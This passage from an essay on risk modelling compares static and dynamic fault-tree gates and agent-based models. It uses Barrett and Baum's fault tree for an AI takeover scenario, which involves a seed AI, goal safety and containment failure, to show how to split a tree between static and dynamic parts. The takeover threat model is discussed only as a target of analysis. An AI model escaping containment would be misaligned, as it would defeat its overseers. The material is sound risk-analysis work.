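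Neither static nor dynamic gates solve this problem by themselves. The analyst can add an event such as "attacker learns when monitors are out of date" and use a different rate once it has occurred, but has to think of that strategy first. Jackson and colleagues mention another approach, agent-based models, which simulate the decisions of many attackers and defenders. These models can produce strategies that the analyst did not list, but they need assumptions about how each side decides, which are at least as hard to check as a failure rate.

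Jackson and colleagues also suggest keeping models static and replacing them often. This could work well for cyberattacks over the next few months, because each new estimate can account for what attackers and defenders have just done. But they doubt the field has enough resources to keep up. Frequent updates also do not help with a decision whose effects depend on events years apart, such as whether to delay a dangerous capability so that alignment can arrive first.

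### Combining the two kinds of tree

An analyst can represent order by making only part of the tree dynamic. As with the ten buildings, each independent group of events whose order matters can have its own small timing model, and static gates can combine the results.

Barrett and Baum's fault tree shows where the boundary between static and dynamic parts might go. Whether superintelligence is possible doesn't depend on the order of events, so that condition can stay static. Whether people make the AI's goals safe in time depends on when someone builds the seed AI. Whether containment fails also depends on that date, because an early seed AI may take off more slowly. Modeling the timing of these two conditions separately and multiplying the results would wrongly treat them as independent, so they belong in one timing model with a single date for the seed AI.
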